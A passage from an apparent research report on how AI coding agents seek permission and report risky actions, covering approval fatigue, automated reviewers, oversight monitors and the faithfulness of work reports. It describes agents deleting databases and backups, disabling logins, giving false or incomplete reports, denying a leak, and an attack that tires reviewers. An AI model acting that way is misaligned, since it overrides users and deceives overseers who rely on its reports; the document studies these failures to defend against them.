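Stating the consequence only helps if the statement is true, and an agent's own description may be false. In Zhong and colleagues' reports where the agent's reaction to the harm was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People tend to publish reports when something has gone badly, so these shares don't describe ordinary sessions. But they do show why an agent that has misunderstood a system should not be the only source of facts about it. If it wrongly believes that the staging server is private, it will clearly and confidently tell the user so.

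Hossain and colleagues take the facts from a monitor that records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects and never reads the agent's account of them. The monitor also tracks where files come from. When the agent creates a file from several others, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input *k*)

This is why report.csv still counts as containing raw invoice data, whatever the agent calls it. The method is deliberately cautious, so it may record a file as originating from something the agent opened but did not copy. The monitor classifies each proposed action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and uses "unknown" when its records are incomplete.

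In a separate test on scripted cases, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It also raised five false alerts on 120 harmless actions. With full records, it caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when part of its records was removed. A request based on such a monitor can still omit the most important fact, and neither the agent nor the user would notice.

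YoloFS, a filesystem by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, so the user can first see what a command actually did to their files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. If a command deleted backups, the user could see exactly which files it had removed before making the deletion final. The backups would take up space until then, though, and a record of file changes can't show whether strangers can reach a server.

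Clear writing can make the user more confident without making the decision better. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's work faster but also gave them false confidence. In the ledger study itself, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the ledger than with the log, but the study assumed that every stated consequence was correct. Hossain and colleagues call for testing whether reviewers notice deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries.

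Links to the evidence are users' main protection against a wrong summary, but the browser data suggest that few people will open them. Supervising an agent is also demanding. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that people who watched over an agent on manipulative websites helped it avoid more of the tricks, but their attention narrowed and their mental load grew. It is safer to put a short piece of evidence in the message, such as "a test restore failed last night", than to rely on the user to look for it.

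### The two prompts rewritten

The login prompt at the start of this section could become:

> Turning off the login will let anyone on the internet open the staging server, which holds a copy of the customer records. The login will come back on at 17:00, or sooner if you run `login on`, but you can't undo any copying that happens before then. You could instead leave the login on and run the same tests with a test account. I have not checked whether the server also stores passwords for other systems.

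The first sentence states who could get in and what they would find, rather than the command itself, because many users will read no further. The command should still be one click away for developers who want to check it. The second sentence states when the exposure will end, how the user can end it sooner, and which part of the harm they could not undo. The agent must schedule the reversal before it promises a time.

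The third sentence offers another way to do what the user wants, and the fourth keeps them from assuming that the agent has checked everything. The buttons should read "Use a test account", "Turn the login off until 17:00" and "Cancel" instead of "Yes" and "No", so that the agent knows what a refusal means. The message doesn't call the change dangerous or reckless, because the user may have a good reason for it and alarming words could lead them to decline work they want.

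A poor prompt for the backups might repeat the user's own words:

> Delete old backups to free disk space? `rm -rf /backups/2025-*`

The user has already decided to delete old backups, so the question gives them nothing to reconsider. The pattern in the command also hides which files it matches. A better request would be:

> This will permanently delete 14 database backups from 2025 and free 210 GB. Last night's backup failed a test restore, and the only backup that has restored correctly is one of these 14. I have not tested the other 13 or checked whether your company is required to keep any of the 14. Clearing this project's build cache would free 180 GB and leave the backups in place.

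The number of files and the year specify exactly what the agent would delete, and the user should be able to open the full list. The user learns from "permanently" how long the effect lasts and that they can't undo it. The second sentence contains the fact most likely to change their mind, and includes the test result so that they don't have to take the agent's word for the risk. The agent also says that the alternative frees less space, because a user who needs all 210 GB would otherwise find out only after choosing it. If the user approves the deletion, the harness should delete only the 14 files on the list and ask again if the command would now match any others.

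When the stakes are low enough for a warning, the agent can leave out most of this. If the server holds only test data and only colleagues can reach it, the agent can write, "The login on the staging server will be off until 17:00, and anyone on the office network can open it. Run `login on` to restore it sooner." The message needs no buttons because the agent keeps working while the user reads, but it must include the command that ends the exposure.

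## How repeated prompts wear out attention

A clear prompt protects users only if they read it. People who answer dozens of prompts a day tend to read fewer of them, because almost all of the actions are safe to approve.

### How approving becomes a habit

Dangerous requests can be rare. Trębacz and colleagues report that in a snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval to go beyond it. An automated reviewer approved 713 of those requests and denied seven. If the reviewer judged them correctly, a person who approved all 720 without reading them would have been right 99% of the time.

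At the median speeds in the Cumulative Consent Ledger study, reading 720 requests properly would take more than three hours with a conventional prompt and more than six and a half hours with the ledger. Nearly all of that time would go to actions that needed no review.

Users also see no immediate consequence when they approve something risky out of habit. Someone who approves an open server login without reading the prompt sees the same result as someone who approves a harmless test, because the agent finishes the work in both cases. If a stranger breaks in through that login a month later, the user may never connect the break-in with the approval.

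Salerno and colleagues note that Codex and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool let users approve an action once or grant permission for a session or longer. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A user who grants the longer permission to stop the interruptions will see no prompt when a later command of the same kind is dangerous.

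### What users approve and what they switch off

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to Anthropic's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer does not get tired, and it approved an even larger share of the requests it reviewed. Anthropic takes the lower approval rate for plans as a sign that users examine them more closely than prompts. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with, such as the general approach or the amount of work.

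Users' settings are stronger evidence that they want the prompts to stop. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. By Anthropic's count, 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow everything run through a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. 62% have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

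A rule that allows every Python command also allows a Python script that disables a login or deletes backups. The user sees no prompt for either, although the settings still appear to require approval for risky commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's staff had such rules. Claude Code's auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules, so the commands still go to its reviewer.

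Some users who turned the prompts off later lost files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent take any action without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the user approved a command whose effect the prompt did not make clear.

Developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The type they least often approved this way was reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21% of all developers surveyed. Reviewing code doesn't replace reviewing actions,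 because an action such as deleting a backup may leave no trace in the code.

Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the survey cannot give a rate for all developers or show what causes the habit. But it suggests that general security advice will not make people read individual prompts.

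### The planted command

Anthropic tested whether people notice one dangerous command among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

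The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the reviewer alone.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. The decline fits alert fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, because testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

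If real users behave the same way, showing fewer prompts would at best bring the catch rate back to about 17%. In the earlier expected-cost example, a question about the office staging server was worth asking only if it stopped at least 42.5% of unwanted actions. Showing fewer prompts would therefore not be enough, and the prompt would also have to make the danger easier to see.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The testers had none of their own projects at risk, and a developer who could lose a customer database may read more carefully. However, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Those who had answered 50 prompts may also have been faster workers from the start, so fatigue may not explain all of the decline.

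The danger of the planted commands was also clear from their text, which made them easier to catch for a reviewer that judges commands by reading them. The reviewer missed 17% of the real cases of overreach described earlier, but Anthropic found that it blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

People have done much better in studies where bad requests were common. In the ledger study, half of all requests were unsafe, and participants with a conventional prompt stopped 45% of those. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who approved each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went too far. The three studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rarity, but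 the 45% and 59.6% rates probably overstate how well people do when a dangerous request comes up once in a long day.

The blogger Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the planted commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resisting hidden instructions. His example is a malicious software package whose setup instructions look like an ordinary step before running tests.

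### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real use. It analyzed sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to such analysis. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a production database.

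At that level or above, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the tester study, but auto mode was still optional then, so the people who chose it may have worked differently or on less sensitive systems. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the comparison could mislead if the safety systems flagged a larger share of sessions in one mode than in the other.

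A user who types "turn off the login on the staging server" has explicitly asked for the action, so the count of unrequested harm excludes it under either mode. An open login that nobody has yet exploited might also get a low severity score, since the user can reverse the setting. A lower rate of unrequested harm is a good reason to prefer auto mode, but it doesn't show that users of auto mode understand the risks of what they request.

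On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The company notes that the data in its post are specific to Claude Code. Many users of the other apps are not developers, and their risks may involve emails, payments or shared documents rather than shell commands.

### What users no longer hear

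A permission prompt at least gives the user a chance to notice a risk. With an automated reviewer, the user may not get that chance, whether the reviewer allows the action or blocks it.

Suppose an agent tries to turn off a login because it makes the tests fail. If the reviewer allows the command, the tests pass and the user may never learn that the server is open. If the reviewer blocks it, the agent looks for another way. Blocking the command is safer for the server, but the user may not learn that the tests depend on a login setting, or that the agent tried to change it.

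In the OpenAI snapshot, the agent found a safer path after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user heard about three of the 720 requests. Auto-review also approves some risky actions because the user explicitly requested them, and users may most need to hear the consequences in those cases.

Manual approval often discloses little, since a user who clicks through a raw command learns nothing from it. But a careful user can stop at the prompt and ask what the command would expose. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often force users to choose between frequent prompts and automated review that gives them little transparency or control. Under automated review, a permission prompt may never appear, so the agent needs a separate way to tell the user about risk.

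### Where to place checks in a long task

Two models treat the user's attention as something to ration. The first, in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), calculates when an agent should pause during a long task to minimize the time the user spends getting it done correctly.

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents. When something went wrong, the participants usually confirmed that the result was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. The model assigns a time to each stage.

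Let *i* be the last step the user has checked and *j* the step after which the agent pauses next. If each stage takes the same time at every step, the expected time from *i* to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error)·V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m)·[(m − i)·t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1)·t_redo + V(m − 1)]

V(i) is the lowest value of T(i, j) over all possible next checks *j*, so it is the expected time under the best schedule from step *i* onward. The second term covers the case in which every step up to *j* was right. The sum covers every possible position of the first mistake, from *i* + 1 to *j*. A program starts at the end of the task and works backwards to find the best next check from every point.

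In a simulated shopping task, the agent took eight steps and got each one right with probability 0.875, so the chance that all eight were right was 0.875⁸, or about 34%. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the agent made a mistake in the first step and the user checked only at the end, the agent had to redo all eight steps, which took 160 seconds. A check after step four would have cut that to 80 seconds. If the mistake was in the last step, the earlier check would have saved no time.

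In the user study, 48 participants supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, sometimes with the model's checks and sometimes with only a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 228.9 seconds with the model's checks and 264.7 seconds with only the final check, a reduction of 13.5%. The model's checks cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Most participants (81%) preferred the extra checks.

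The model has two important gaps when applied to actions that raise risk. It measures harm only as lost time, but no amount of time can restore the last good backup once it is deleted. It also assumes that users can tell right results from wrong ones when they check. A staging server with its login turned off looks normal, so a user could confirm that step, and the model would then count everything up to that point as correct.

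Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other costs and require checks before high-stakes actions. The agent would then have to pause before deleting the backups, even if the time-saving schedule placed the next check several steps later. The schedule could still suit risks that the user can undo, such as a changed setting, because a pause that already interrupts the user is a good time to mention them.

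### A reviewer who tires

The second model lets the user's attention run down. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates a person who becomes less reliable as an agent's guard, an automatic check on each action, sends them more requests. After *ℓ* requests, the chance that this person catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

*C* is the number of requests the person can review before getting tired. When *C* is 25, they catch all dangerous actions up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. The formula doesn't account for the person resting.

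The guard gives each of 125 agent actions a risk score and sends those above a threshold to the person for review. Dangerous actions run without review if it sends too few, but if it sends too many, the person gets tired and approves later ones. The results show the share of dangerous actions that run for either reason.

| Requests the person can review before tiring | Best share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the guard sends everything |
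|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan chose a formula for fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the existence of a best point below 100% follows from that formula. The 64% and 72% are also not targets for ordinary work, because the test set consisted mostly of hard cases. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions needed approval or blocking. If only one action in a hundred needed attention, the best share would probably be far lower.

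The labels are open to dispute. Three language models playing reviewers with different attitudes to risk agreed only moderately. The most relaxed labeled 87 actions safe, and the most cautious labeled 45. A guard tuned to one person's idea of danger could therefore send another person many requests they consider pointless.

Anthropic's tester data support the idea that people catch less as prompts accumulate, but they don't fit the shape of Turan's curve. Turan's simulated person catches everything at first and never catches less than 20%, whereas the testers caught about 17% at the start. Turan's model may therefore underestimate how much danger gets through.

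The simulation also suggests that an attacker could tire out a reviewer by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of the harmless actions for review, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26%, the attack kept failing until there were about 100. An agent that asks about every trivial change could tire out its user in the same way by accident, just before asking about something important like the backups.

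### Whether human approval is indispensable

Wang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that people must stay involved in security decisions about agents, mainly because a user's instruction rarely contains everything that matters. A model can't infer from "fix this bug" how much risk the user will accept, and a more capable model would still lack that information. They also argue that an attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a second model that checks it. They consider a rule or approval from the user more reliable than a model's guess about what the user wants.

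They criticize approval as it works today, describing users as "OK-button machines" and saying that no existing mechanism combines low effort with strong protection. They respond to the objection that people can't review everything by proposing to design better ways for users to take part, just as browser makers made security warnings simpler and less frequent.

Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent approval requests make systems less safe, because frustrated users switch off the sandbox, write rules that are too broad or approve commands they don't understand. They report that Auto-review stops to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval does, and that it caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far, including by weakening security or performing irreversible operations. They caution that Auto-review guarantees nothing, and that a model hiding its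 intentions could make a harmful request look harmless.

One of Wang and colleagues' arguments has since weakened. They noted that, as of April 2026, all 21 production systems in their survey kept people involved, and none had adopted the academic methods that rely on a model to check each action against the user's intent. Automated reviewers that consider the user's intent have since become central to OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents. But both agents can still stop and ask the user after repeated denials, so neither company has removed people altogether.

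Much of the disagreement comes from treating approval as a single task when it involves two. The first is spotting a dangerous command, which the available evidence suggests an automated reviewer does better than a user answering routine prompts. The second is deciding whether to accept a risk. An automated reviewer may recognise that an open login is dangerous, but it can't tell whether the developer has remembered the customer records or whether a day of testing is worth the exposure. Only the user, or whoever is responsible for the records, can decide whether to accept the risk, and they need to hear about it first.

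Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and its engineers say auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement" for careful human review there. The harder problem is keeping people careful enough to do that review when most of their other work no longer requires it.

### Ways to ask less without hiding risk

Every way of reducing prompts changes what the user finds out.

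| Remedy | What the user hears | What the user may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer and graver prompts | Each serious risk, before the action | Smaller risks, unless the agent reports them separately |
| Approval of a whole plan | The risks the agent expects, before work begins | Risks that appear during the work |
| Grouped notices | Several risks in one message | The chance to stop an action before it runs |
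| Automated review with escalation | The risks the reviewer passes on | Risks that the reviewer allows, or that it blocks and the agent avoids another way |

Reserving prompts for serious actions fits what developers say they want. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted an agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Wang and colleagues cite a research system called RTBAS, which asks only about risky actions and stopped every targeted attack in controlled tests with a 2% loss in usefulness. No production system that Wang and colleagues surveyed had adopted it. As with the expected-cost rule, the user hears nothing if the system underestimates the risk.

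A plan lets the user object before any work starts, and one decision can cover many steps. But a plan becomes outdated when the facts change, as with Grigorev's state file, and the harness should then prompt the user again.

Grouped notices suit small risks that the user can undo. After an hour's work, an agent might report that it has switched off one login, widened access to two folders and left a test account active. The most serious item should come first so that the user doesn't miss it. The agent should report an open server without waiting for a weekly summary, because at the 1% daily chance of discovery used earlier, there is about a 7% chance that somebody finds it within seven days. Before deleting the last good backup, the agent should ask the user rather than just send a notice.

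Yan's experiment is the most direct comparison of automated review with other designs. In it, 113 people supervised the same simulated day in one of three ways. The first group was asked to approve each of the 18 actions. For the second, a model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

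| Design | Average number of prompts | Actions beyond the task that did not run | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| User approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 s |
| Model passes some actions to the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 s |
| User sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 s |

The model passed all seven actions that went beyond the task to users for approval, but users approved them 46.1% of the time. Detecting these actions was therefore not enough when the final decision depended on a person reading a prompt. Some approvals may have been reasonable, because Yan counted any action the task didn't call for as going too far, and most people let the assistant phone the airport about a flight. But more than a third let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

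Rules set in advance did worst, partly because people avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions when the action came up. They then approved about two thirds of the prompts for actions beyond the task. Yan recruited some members of this group later than the others, without random assignment. The simulated day took only a few minutes, so the experiment can't show what months of prompts would do.

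Claude Code's auto mode blocks a dangerous action first and involves the user later, if at all, whereas the reviewer in Yan's study always passed it to the user. Blocking is safer when the user approves everything, but passing the action on tells the user more. A harness could block dangerous actions the user never requested and pass on requested ones with a statement of what they would expose.

When the reviewer allows a requested change that the user can undo, such as turning off the login, the harness can show a short warning without stopping the work. Yan and Anthropic measured whether actions went ahead, so their results don't show whether users would read or understand such a warning.

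## Reporting what remains exposed when the task is done

Under automated review, a user can give an agent a task, leave, and come back hours later to a finished result and a work report. If the agent turned off a login along the way, nobody saw it happen, and the report may be the user's only chance to find out before something goes wrong.

### What one sentence can prevent

Suppose the login on the public staging server is still off when the agent finishes, and the agent doesn't mention this in its report. If the team notices only after 90 days, then at the 1% daily risk assumed earlier, the chance that somebody has already abused the server is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. If the agent does mention it and the user restores the login after one day, the chance is 1%. At the invented cost of $100,000 for a break-in, the expected loss falls from about $59,500 to $1,000. Even if users acted on only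 one such report in ten, mentioning the login would save almost $6,000 per report on average.

The user does not have to read the report at once. If they open a Friday report on Monday and restore the login that day, they have run a risk of about 3%. Most of the danger comes from the login staying off for weeks because nobody knows about it.

If an agent has deleted a backup, its report can prompt the user to make a new one. The earlier example assumed a 5% chance of needing the backup within a year. If the user makes a working backup the next day, they go without one for a day instead of a year, and the chance of needing a backup and not having one falls to about one in 7,000.

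### How much of the work a report covers

SWE-chat is a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while coding agents worked on their projects. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the agents' final reports with logs of their actions in 5,115 of these sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. The true coverage is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, even when the claim summed up several edits.

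A report that listed all 59 actions would be as long as the log, so most of these omissions are harmless. Important actions are much rarer. Across the collection, 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes. That is about one for every five sessions, so an agent could mention them all without making its reports much longer. But the pattern would miss a login that an agent switched off by editing a settings file.

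Reports were also less reliable when an agent had departed from its stated plan. The further it departed, the more the steps in its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. For example, an agent might plan to use a test account, find that it doesn't work, and turn off the login instead. A report that followed this pattern would describe the testing but not mention that the agent had turned off the login. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not tell from their data why this happens.

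### False and unsupported claims

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from SWE-chat, one per session, and compared each with the conversation and tool records that came before it. They found that 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's own records supported, and 100 contained two or more.

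They separately analysed 339 claims that the agent admitted were inaccurate or unsupported after a user challenged them. The table shows the four categories they found, with invented examples for the login. Some claims belong to more than one category, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Share of claims | What it could look like with the login |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent edits the setting to restore the login but does not restart the server, and reports that the login is back on. |
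| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A check of the login returns an error, and the agent reports that it passed. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent writes that the setting resets itself overnight, without having established this. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent tests the login on another server and gives the result for the staging server. |

In one real session, an agent sent out a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had tested an older version, and the new one had not yet started. If the fix had been meant to close a security hole, the user would have thought it was closed while it was still open.

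These shares describe errors that users noticed. A user who tries a feature soon finds out if it doesn't work, which may be partly why overstated success is so common among these errors. A server without a login still works, so a false statement about it could go unchallenged for months.

Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity, not counting the time users spent reading and typing. The median was 5.57 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. Some users were probably annoyed by software that still didn't work, not just by the report.

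### Checking reports against records

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a tool that checks a report before anyone has complained about it. It uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and receives both the report and the records of the work behind it. It picks out the claims it can check, compares each one with those records using the four categories as a guide, and marks it as faithful or unfaithful, with evidence. The researchers compared the tool with a baseline in which the same model received the same material and was simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

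They scored both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. For each kind of claim, faithful and unfaithful, they calculated an F1 score from precision (the share of the tool's labels that were right) and recall (the share of such claims that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector's F1 was 88.91% for unfaithful claims and 97.21% for faithful ones. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, was 93.06%, against 80.42% for the baseline. The main improvement was in detecting unfaithful claims. FaithDetector caught 86.98% of them, while the baseline caught 59.71%.

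About one in eleven of FaithDetector's alarms was false. In one case, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards. The command normally creates that file, and the human annotators had accepted the claim. The tool is therefore better suited to flagging doubtful claims for a reviewer than to rejecting reports by itself.

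### When the report never mentions the login

FaithDetector starts from the claims in an agent's report. Suppose an agent turns off the login to get the tests to pass and reports only "All 48 tests pass." The report counts as faithful because the claim is true and the records support it. The taxonomy's eleven subtypes all classify claims that an agent made, so none covers a risk that the agent left out. Yang and colleagues also warn that rewarding agents in training only for avoiding false claims would favour omission.

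Counting only false claims can also make an agent look honest when it fails to disclose what it left undone. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models sets of files to review and checked the logs to see which files they had read. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. It falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of those runs. In another 27.5%, it made no such claim but did not disclose that it had left files unopened.

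Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share of any model, but it didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gap in the rest. A test that counted only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 far ahead of Claude Opus 5, even though Grok-4.6 misled readers more often overall (75.6% compared with 59.0%).

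Besides failing to report work they had not done, agents also leave out risks that arose during the work, as Jha and colleagues found when they simulated everyday errors. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a routine data task in a folder with a planted file that could run hidden code. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 49 of those the final report did not mention the security problem.

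The agents expressed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of the 62 trials, so in at least 33 they recognised it but left it out of the report. In three reports, the agents mentioned the file but wrongly said that its code had not run, in one case after it had run 19 times. The study ran only six trials per model in one simple harness, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

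### How to test for omission

To measure what an agent leaves out of its report, a tester needs a list of changes that does not come from the agent. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) produced such a list by recording the state of a database, including its data, user accounts and settings, before and after each task. They then checked whether the agent's report mentioned what had changed.

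One of their tasks resembles the backup request. The agent learned that the disk was 95% full and that it had to reduce usage at once. The prompt did not mention that the database contained a backup copy of the orders table. In 72 trials, agents destroyed protected records in that copy.

Across all the tasks in the main experiment, 739 trials caused damage. In at least 149 of them, or 20.2%, the agent left no usable account of the damage. In 123 of these, the agent never wrote a report, nearly always because it had used up its allowed turns. In at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write, the agent missed or denied the damage. The models were small enough to run on a laptop, so the rates may be quite different for leading products.

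A developer can fix missing reports without improving the agent's honesty. The agent can record each exposure when it creates one, and the harness can show the user that list if the agent stops early.

The same method could test whether agents disclose risk-raising actions. Before the task, the tester would record who can reach the server, which pages require a login, which accounts and access keys exist, what the firewall allows, and which backups restore. The tester would record all of this again afterwards and compare the differences with the report. If *C* is the number of security-relevant changes and *D* is the number of those that the report discloses, then

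omission rate = 1 − D / C

Suppose an agent turns off the login, opens a port in the firewall and creates a test account, but reports only the account. Its omission rate is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. The formula counts all three changes equally, so the tester should give separate results for serious exposures that are still open.

Comparing only the start and end of a task would miss temporary exposures. If an agent turns off the login for two hours and then restores it, the two records are identical, but a stranger may have copied the customer data in between. In the planted-file study, the hidden code ran in 62 trials, and in 10 of them agents had deleted or overwritten its trace by the end. The researchers knew this because a monitor outside the agent's environment had recorded every file change. A test for omission also needs a continuous record.

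The test must also check more than whether the report names the right object. Kaya and colleagues counted a change as reported if the report contained the object's name, so "tidied up orders_backup" would pass even though a reader might not realise that the backup was gone. In a stricter test, someone who has not seen the work would read the report and then say what is exposed, to whom, and how to end the exposure. The test should include tasks that create no risk, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by listing every change it made.

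Operators can use the same comparison in everyday work. Kaya and colleagues advise them to decide what to restore by comparing the database's state before and after the task, rather than trusting the agent's report. A harness could make this comparison automatically for logins, firewall rules and backups, and add to the report any change the agent left out.

### A leak the agent denied and a deletion it called final

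The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested agents on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*). In one case, an agent handled a refund for a customer whose file contained internal warnings. Company policy was to pass such cases to a supervisor without telling the customer about the warnings, and the agent noted this correctly in its reasoning.

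The agent then sent the customer a message that began appropriately but also listed the internal warnings, including a "critical" risk level and concerns about past refunds. In its summary of the conversation, it wrote that it had informed the customer without revealing internal risk flags. A supervisor who read only the summary would have had no reason to check the message. Leaving the leak out of the summary would have been bad, but denying it was worse, because a careful supervisor who wondered whether the flags had been revealed would have found a false answer.

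Baek and colleagues also found agents claiming to have removed sensitive information or sent a message when the log contained no such action. These are individual cases from a review of selected runs, so they don't measure how common the problem is. Because agents can make such false claims, the harness should check a claim that something is safe, such as "the login is back on", against the server itself.

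Replit's agent made the opposite error in July 2025, after it deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. In a post reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that Replit had said a rollback, meaning a return to an earlier version, was "impossible in this case", but that "the rollback did work".

According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin suspected that the agent either had made up its answer or lacked information about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced improvements to the rollback system, along with automatic separation of development and production databases.

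A user who believes data is gone may stop looking for it while it can still be recovered. In the ClickHouse database, for instance, a user can normally restore a deleted table for only 480 seconds. Grigorev got his data back from a snapshot he could not see himself. An agent that finds no way to restore something should say that it found none and name anyone else who might have a copy, such as the hosting company. It should call the loss permanent only if it has confirmed that.

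### The parts of a disclosure entry

A disclosure entry is the part of a work report that describes one exposure. It contains much of the same information as a warning given before the action, but the agent can now report what happened instead of what it predicted. Each of the entry's eight parts prevents a particular misunderstanding.

| Part | What to write | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
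| What changed | The setting, file or account, and the system it belongs to | The reader checks the wrong server. |
| What is now possible | The harm in plain words, such as "read the customer records" | The reader takes the change for a technical detail. |
| For whom | Who could do it, or who would bear the loss | The reader can't tell an office server from a public one. |
| Since when | The time at which the exposure began | Nobody knows which access logs to search. |
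| What limits it | A timer, firewall rule or spare copy, and whether the agent has seen it work | The reader relies on a timer that never runs. |
| How to reverse it | The command, any deadline, and what it will not undo | The reader puts it off, or believes that reversing it undoes all the harm. |
| Who should act, and by when | A person or role, and a time | Everybody assumes that somebody else will do it. |
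| What the agent did not check | Gaps that could change what the reader does next | The reader takes silence as an all-clear. |

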